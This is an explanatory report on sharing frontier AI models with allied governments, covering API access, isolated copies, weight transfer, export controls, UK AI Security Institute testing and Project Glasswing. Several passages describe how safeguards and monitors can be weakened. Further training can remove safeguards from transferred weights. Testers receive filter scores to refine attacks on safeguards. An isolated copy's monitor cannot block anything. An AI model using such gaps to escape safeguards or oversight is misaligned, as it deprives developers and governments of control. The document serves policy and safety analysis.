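# Sharing frontier AI models with allied governments through limited API access and isolated copies

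## What an ally receives when a model is shared

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company can share such a model with an allied government in several ways, ranging from briefing officials on test results to handing over the files that make up the model. These arrangements differ in what the ally can do with the model, what the ally reveals about itself by using it, and how easily someone else can take the model away.

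Many American allies could afford to run a strong AI model, but almost none could train one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. They expect a single large training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if present trends continue. By contrast, they estimate that domestic computers able to run a finished model for a government's sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

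Cyber defence has made access to frontier models urgent for allies. In July 2026 the British and American governments' model testers published results from a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Defenders can use the same skill to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, though this is the company's account of its own product. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, so an ally without a frontier model is not defenceless today, but its exposure grows as the models improve.

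### Weights, inference and safeguards

Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. A user sends a prompt, and the computers use the weights to produce a text response. Inference does not change the weights.

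Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. In 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* describes three layers of safeguards in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Separate software monitors use in real time and can sometimes intervene. A usage policy contractually forbids certain uses.

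When a model leaves its developer, what it learned in training goes with it because that learning is stored in the weights. Monitoring software works only if whoever runs the computers keeps it switched on, and a contract is enforceable only to the extent that someone can detect a breach and act on it.

### Six forms of sharing

These arrangements involve four parties. The developer trains the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon or Microsoft, often owns the computers that run it. The home government, usually the American one, has legal power over both companies. The recipient is the allied government or one of its agencies. The developer and host can be separate companies even for restricted models. For example, OpenAI announced in December 2026 that eligible Amazon cloud customers could use OpenAI's specialised cyber models there.

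In a **briefing**, the developer or a government that has tested the model tells the ally what the model can do. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several American agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, its restricted model of April 2026. An ally that received only a briefing would learn what to prepare for but could not check the findings or use the model.

**Time-limited testing access.** Officials or their experts send the model their own prompts for some days or weeks. The access they get varies a good deal. The testers in the July comparison ran the American models with the surrounding safeguards disabled to measure the models' full capabilities, but another tester may get only the filtered version. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises developers for setting these terms ad hoc, with no agreed definition of "adequate"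 access. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have received. Two allies may therefore both say they have tested a model but have learned quite different things about it.

**API access.** An application programming interface (API) lets the ally's software use the model over a network while the weights stay on computers run by the developer or its cloud provider. This access can support heavy use. OpenAI gives NATO's communications agency access to cyber-defence models in this way. According to company figures reported in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month.

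**A dedicated instance in a cloud region.** The developer delivers the model to a cloud host, which runs it in a chosen group of data centres and may reserve machines for one customer. The host can prevent the developer from seeing customers' prompts. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this in a similar service, although many customers share it, so it is not strictly a dedicated instance. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns, one per developer in each region, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. Data may also be stored outside the chosen region. If a customer lets AWS send requests to other regions for processing, AWS stores the retained prompts and answers there.

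An **isolated copy** is a separate instance of the model that runs on a closed network for one customer, cut off from the developer's public service. The best public evidence on how one works comes from an American customer, the Department of War, which has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ends once it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the prompts. An improved version arrives only as a whole new model, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

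These findings are based on Anthropic's sworn statements, and the company had an interest in showing that it held no hidden control. The government had an equally strong interest in proving that it did, since it had called Anthropic a risk to military supply chains partly on that ground. But the government produced no evidence of a back door and dropped the claim. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had also told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", so its account was the same in both cases.

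**Transfer of the weights.** The ally receives the model's weights and can run, copy and retrain the model as it sees fit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a managed version, in which a licensed body in each allied country would receive the model, adapt it to particular uses and offer API access to domestic users. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points to the military appeal of holding the weights, which let a government train the model further on classified data and deploy it without the vendor. The recipient also controls the safeguards, even those built into the weights, because further training can remove them. A contract does little to stop a recipient who ignores it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, cites the alleged military use of Meta's freely downloadable models, whose licence forbade such use.

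An isolated copy is easy to confuse with a transfer because both put the weights on a machine outside the developer's control. Unlike a transfer, an isolated copy is a sealed system that the recipient can use, with technical protections meant to keep the weights from leaving it.

The table gives the usual answers to five questions about each form. Individual contracts can depart from them.

| Form | Who holds the weights? | Who sees the prompts? | Who applies the safeguards? | Who can update the model? | Who can switch it off? |
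|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on results | Developer | The ally sends none | Developer | Developer | The ally has no access to lose; briefings can stop |
| Time-limited testing | Developer or its cloud host | Developer, unless the terms prevent it | Developer, which may disable some for testers | Developer | Developer; access also lapses on a set date |
| API access | Developer or its cloud host | Developer or host, often through automated review | Developer, sometimes with the host | Developer | Developer or host |
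| Dedicated instance in a cloud region | Cloud host | Host; developer only if the terms allow it | Developer sets the rules, host helps to enforce them | Developer supplies a new version, host installs it | Host, or developer by withdrawing the model |
| Isolated copy | Recipient, or a contractor that runs the closed network | Recipient | Recipient, apart from what training built in | Developer supplies a new version, recipient tests and accepts it | Recipient or its contractor |
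| Transfer of the weights | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient, which can also remove them | Recipient, by further training | Recipient |

The home government has no column because it acts through the companies under its law. It can order a developer or host to end API access immediately, as the American government in effect did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who reached the models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the developer was the one required to comply. Using a separate host therefore does not protect an ally from such an order. The home government has slower means of acting against an isolated copy on an ally's premises. It can stop the developer from sending the next version or helping with the present one. The ally would keep a working model that falls further behind each month.

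The answers in the middle rows, such as who can read an agency's prompts, can also change quickly. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* page allowed customers to use certain models only if they agreed to share their prompts with the developer. By November, AWS had stopped sharing prompts with developers. For Anthropic's Fable models, it instead kept prompts and responses in its own systems for up to 30 days, where its staff might review them.

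### One request by two routes

Suppose that an ally's cyber agency wants a model to look for flaws in the secret source code of a military radio.

Over an API, the agency's software sends the code and an instruction across an encrypted connection to the provider's computers. Encryption protects the code in transit, but the model ordinarily needs readable text. Filters check the request and may refuse it, because a search for exploitable flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude similarly refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. If the filters allow the radio request, the model reads the code and returns a list of weaknesses.

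The provider then keeps a record of the exchange. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* terms, which apply to its strongest models, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it. Automated systems search them for harmful content. For the ally, a leak of this record would be worse than a leak of the code alone, because the record also lists the code's vulnerabilities. Rules on classified information would normally forbid the agency from sending such material. The cloud approvals that the American government gave Claude in June 2025 were the highest of their kind, but they covered only unclassified information.

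With an isolated copy, the agency sends the code to a machine inside its closed network. The model produces the same sort of list, but the request and any log stay on that network, so the developer does not learn that the radio exists.

The developer also does not learn what the agency asks next. If an analyst tells the model to write an attack on another country's telephone network, the model may refuse because of its training, but no one at the developer will see the request. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's ban on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare was a purely contractual limit that the company had no technical means to enforce.

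So the ally's secrecy conflicts with the provider's oversight, and developers have practical reasons to want the logs. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that checking each request separately will miss the most sophisticated misuse, which is spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen login details are hard to spot without a record of normal use. This applies to friendly governments too, since a thief can use a trustworthy agency's account. On an isolated copy, only the agency is in a position to notice.

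Two developers are trying to monitor business customers' use for safety while seeing less of their data. Anthropic lets the customer store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan the logs and send any warning to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. OpenAI is testing a system that would send the company only a narrow safety signal and retain no customer data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Either might suit an ally's sensitive but unclassified work, but both need a connection to the service, so neither helps with material that must stay on a closed network.

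An ally that receives an isolated copy must still trust the developer to have trained the model carefully, because the ally did not train it and cannot tell from the weights how it will behave. In its memorandum against Anthropic, the Department of War warned of a "black box" with possible hidden biases, though the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. An ally can test its copy before relying on it, as the department does, but testing does not remove the need for that trust.

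### The export licence

The home government's main legal instrument is the export licence, which is official permission to supply a controlled technology to foreign persons or countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which items need a licence, and a company must obtain it before supplying them. The system developed around things that cross a border, such as a drive of model weights sent to an ally's data centre. It fits API access badly because the weights stay at home. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The June 2026 order nevertheless required a licence for foreign access to running models.

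A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the standing control on the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The gain for allies is limited, because the department can still write to a single company about a single model under the broader Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the June order drew on. The administration also influences access outside the licensing system. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration had still not published its framework for such decisions in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether the framework allows a developer to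 share a covered model with a foreign government at all.

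## Britain's AI Security Institute and access for testing

Britain has tested unreleased American models for longer than any other ally. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this testing to measure what new models can do and how well their safeguards work. AISI has no legal power to demand models, so it relies on companies to provide them voluntarily. In September 2026, the American government reportedly asked two of these companies to delay British access.

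### From the Bletchley summit to joint tests

The arrangement goes back to the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments and leading developers agreed there that states should help to test the most powerful models before and after release. The agreement had no legal force and left companies to decide when to hand over a model and on what terms. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute at about the same time and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

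The institute had little access to models at first. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let it test a model before release, though Google DeepMind was a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

By the end of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found a way to give AISI access to a model before release. AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the two institutes cautioned that their time had been limited.

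A minister has since told Parliament that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with" all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to an exchange published by Westminster Brief. Engaging with a company can involve much less than testing its models. *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, published by The Decoder in April 2026, reported that AISI had tested at least 16 models, three of them frontier models that it tested before their public launch.

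### What testers need that users do not

An ordinary customer gets a finished model with its filters on and a usage cap. This access is enough for most work, but a tester would learn too little from it.

Testers need access to a model before its general release, so that the company can still fix problems and defenders can prepare. But the version they test may differ from the one people end up using. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 and then received a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot of the same model), which did much better at simulated attacks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concluded that later versions of one model can change the estimate of what frontier AI can do. Testers who see only one early version may therefore underestimate the released product.

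Testers also need the safeguards switched off, as in the July comparison, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have carried out the attack. Results without safeguards are a poor guide to what the public could get from the same model.

Testing also requires heavy use of a model. In its spring tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated network, so ten attempts could use a billion. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the newest ones can do. A tester held to an ordinary customer's usage limit would be forced to underestimate them too.

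Technical help matters most when testers are attacking a model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had given the British and American institutes prototypes of its filters, versions of its system with different levels of protection, and the scores the filters assigned to each request. With the scores, a tester can see how close an attack came to succeeding and adjust the next attempt, whereas a real attacker usually sees only a refusal.

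AISI doesn't need a model's weights for any of this. Its published cyber tests need only a way to send the model instructions and let it operate a computer. AISI can download the weights of open models, and it has tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. There is no public record of a company giving it the weights of a closed frontier model. If AISI works through the developer's own service, it has no copy to re-examine once its access ends.

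AISI also has no veto, so if it warns a company that a model is dangerous, the company decides what to do. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic promised a House of Commons committee that they would respond to such a warning, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence services produced convincing evidence against it. OpenAI's representative said his company could halt deployment or training if it controlled the model. Both pointed out that developers do not always control a model that another firm hosts.

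### What the tests found in 2026

In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, the attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI built it because earlier tests measured single skills, such as finding one flaw in a program, while a real intrusion combines many skills across many machines.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April it completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, where the April version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten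 attempts.

These networks were easy targets. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the models initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

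AISI also tracks how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks by estimating the longest task a model can complete four times out of five, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The figures for the newest models are uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the models were succeeding at nearly all of them.

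So AISI built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on its machines to block suspicious activity. AISI did not deliberately include a route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

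In each run of the simulation, the model started from one computer, with no login details, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from a company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

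AISI published this result with many caveats. A mistake in the network's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. No security team was monitoring the network, which was small and had none of the cloud services most organisations now rely on. The router mistake weakens any claim about the models' ability to break in from outside, but it does less to explain what they did once inside, where they formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also shows that the test was not trivial.

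TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the prime minister received the findings before publication on 1 December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, advised organisations to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It did not say that AI could now reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

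### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

AISI's position with Anthropic looked secure until September 2026. On 16 June, in the week after an American order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

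Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access. The Financial Times reported this about a week later. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claims that comparable American organisations did get access, and that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch. British officials, whom the newspaper did not name, feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies.

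Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the American government to extend access at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter that the institute lacked access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, according to the letter, Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. Anthropic did not publicly explain the restriction.

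A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. An unnamed senior administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The two companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

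Two officials from different governments described the same request, which is fairly good evidence that it was made. The request is not public, and its date and exact terms are unclear. It is therefore hard to say whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which had launched more than three weeks before the Politico story. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

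The American official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier joint tests, unless he meant only recent models. It could be consistent with the testing of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in the same week as Mythos 5.1. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said on the record that AISI had tested Astra before public release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, but American agencies could have tested it before AISI did.

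As reported, the request set an order of testing and did not bar the British from testing. In practice, testing second could differ little from not testing. A company may have only a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and if the American review takes up most of that time, the British would get the model just before its release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Reuters asked representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic about it and got no immediate response (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit,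 called this a reversal of American policy and cited the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied for it.

Narayan's word "retain" was consistent with the government's never having confirmed a general loss of access. He said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was unclear from his speech whether either company had resumed sharing.

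The evidence that AISI has regained access to unreleased models is now stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. When AISI published its Zero Energy results in December, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had gone on sale about two weeks earlier, well after the reported reversal. For Anthropic, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the Telegraph's claim that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI models and says that AISI expects to test other companies' models on the network in future.

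Narayan did not promise that the access would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Does voluntary access have teeth?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote in response to the Mythos 5.1 story that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. The British government had shown little interest in this a year earlier. Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

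The usual argument is that AISI does not need to compel companies to give it access because it is useful to them. It has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, including some hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Decoder credits this expertise for AISI's early access to Mythos, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Companies want to learn about attacks before criminals use them, and they have acted on the testers' findings. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had restructured its safeguards because of one attack the government testers discovered.

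The European Union has more AI law than Britain but less access to models for testing. Its AI Act puts binding duties on developers, and its AI Office employs more than 125 people, but in the autumn of 2025 the office was struggling to fill senior posts and match private-sector pay. When AISI published results on Mythos Preview in April, Germany's cybersecurity agency had only managed to talk to Anthropic about the model. The EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation.

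I think this comparison supports the argument that skill gets AISI access, but only when a company's government does not intervene. AISI was just as skilled in September as it had been in April, and it still did not get Mythos 5.1. If the White House request was the cause, more skill would not have helped.

A legal power to require testing would also have limits. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but Mythos 5.1 was offered only to American organisations, so there was no British sale to block. The EU had the same problem with Mythos Preview. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. EU guidelines do extend the law to some models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service in the EU, but European testers had still not received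 a copy. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

AISI's access therefore depends largely on how Washington sees foreign testers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats the American lead in AI as a security asset, and that a network of institutes with early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against the bleakest version of this view, since British lobbying apparently changed the policy within weeks. But it also fits his view that Washington decides who gets access.

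If Britain lost early access altogether, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test open models without anyone's permission. AISI estimates that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so Britain could lose roughly that much warning time. That is a long delay at the current pace, since less than eight months passed between the first completed attack on The Last Ones and the results on Zero Energy.

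In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for legislation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. AISI would supply the technical evidence. Such a regulator could keep an untested model off the British market, but it would have little power over a model that an American company offered only in the United States at its government's request.

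## Project Glasswing and the unequal access of allies

A few weeks of testing can show a government what attackers may soon be able to do. But to repair its own systems, the government has to keep running the model on its code as the code changes. In April 2026 Anthropic began offering this kind of access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. The first partners it named were all American. Over the next two months the European Commission and many other organisations pressed for access, and OpenAI offered Europe its own cyber models.

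### How Glasswing shared the model

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April and said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It first had to develop safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

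Glasswing gave its members API access. They sent their code to the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. They could use it to scan their own software and the open-source software they relied on, examine finished programs without the source code, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. After that, Project Glasswing members would pay $25 for each million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. At those prices, NATO's highest monthly use of OpenAI's models, 300 billion tokens, would cost at least $7.5 million. A small ally could therefore get permission to use Mythos Preview but be unable to afford much use.

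Anthropic chose members by how much damage an attack on their software could do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure was not a formal threshold, but choosing members this way favours companies with customers all over the world over small states such as Estonia, where an attack that paralysed the whole state could affect fewer than two million people.

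New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The June announcement did not list those requirements, but Anthropic has since published the rules for the Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing in October. Glasswing members moved to the program's highest tier, Specialized Access. An organisation applying for that tier must use login methods that resist phishing, manage the devices its staff work on, control outgoing network traffic and run background checks. It can give access to no more than 25 people.

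Members must also let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse, unless they have an exemption. This applies even when they use another company's cloud. On Google's agent platform, for example, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also explains that the company might turn an applicant down if someone could divert the model to other uses or compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every new applicant together with the American government. An allied defence contractor could therefore face both Anthropic's caution and a review involving a foreign government.

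### Which allies got in

Britain had Mythos Preview in April because AISI was testing it, but the European Commission was still waiting in May. Croft (2026), in *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model*, reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed possible access. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, wrote that the EU was still pressing Anthropic for Mythos. Neither account reports an outright refusal.

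Unlike most Glasswing members, the Commission also wanted the model for regulatory purposes. Its AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, and the Commission said that access to a model would let it follow the deployment closely and address security concerns. Anthropic had designed Glasswing for organisations that repair software, which may help explain why the talks moved slowly.

On 2 June Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the American government, existing partners and the security industry. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

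Unnamed sources provided the names that became public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* includes the newspaper's list of countries, and Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

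| Who reportedly had access by June 2026 | Source | Did Anthropic confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven American launch partners | Anthropic | Yes, by name |
| More than 40 other organisations from April | Anthropic | Number only |
| AISI, for testing | AISI's published results | Yes, Anthropic cites the results |
| About 150 organisations from June | Anthropic | Number and industries only |
| NATO and ENISA | Financial Times, via SiliconANGLE | Not in its announcement |
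| Organisations in Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland | One person who spoke to the Financial Times, via Glenbrook | Not in its announcement |
| The Five Eyes and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK | Unnamed sources, via Latent Space | Not in its announcement |

The list of countries does little to show whether governments have joined. The new members in Japan, for example, could be banks or software companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that access had reached more than 200 "companies and governments" after two months of lobbying. Anthropic did not say in its own announcement that any foreign government had joined.

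The evidence is strongest for ENISA, which began testing a Mythos model only in September. The American order that suspended foreign access to Mythos 5 in June may have caused part of the delay. Either way, the June report did not reliably indicate when ENISA would start work.

### OpenAI's offer to Europe

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the company's cyber model on 7 May, a month after Glasswing began. By 11 May George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, had written to the Commission to offer access. He called the offer the OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan.

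OpenAI's plan covered more kinds of recipient than Glasswing did. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies. *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the AI Office, a regulator, would get both that model and the general GPT-5.5. OpenAI still limited the preview to security teams it had vetted.

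Regnier welcomed the offer, but the reports from May do not describe the Commission using the cyber model. Some European companies already had GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* names Deutsche Telekom, BBVA, Telefónica, Sophos and Scalable Capital among them.

TechRepublic also suggested, based on AISI's tests, that GPT-5.5 would let European institutions protect themselves as well as Mythos could. The tests partly support this, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the April version of Mythos Preview, though the newer version of Mythos Preview did better. But AISI tested how well the models attack, and the results don't show how well either would find flaws in a government's own software.

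By November there was firmer evidence that allies were using OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how NATO's core institutions get access through Daybreak, the company's programme for authorised security work. Defenders in the programme use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. NATO's communications agency manages the arrangement, which does not by itself give member states access for their national networks.

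OpenAI also has partnerships with ENISA and the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany and Poland, Yeni Şafak reported. Ukraine, which is not a NATO member, uses the company's tools against threats to civilian infrastructure. In the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, participants built AI agents for cyber operations and tested them in an environment that used Daybreak.

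The number of tokens NATO uses does not measure how many flaws it has found or repaired. Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's communications agency, said that studying its token use would help the alliance control costs and "evaluate competing solutions", so NATO seems open to other suppliers.

### Access to the newer models

In June Anthropic was planning a formal programme to decide who could use Mythos 5 and later models. In August it widened access to Mythos 5's cyber capabilities, partly through security companies that build the model into their own services. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes a fund that gives open-source developers $35 million in free use.

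Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at its launch on 1 September. On 6 October, Anthropic opened it to applicants through the expanded Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing members did not need fresh approval for the current models. If NATO and ENISA were members, as the Financial Times reported, they could get Mythos 5.1 under these terms.

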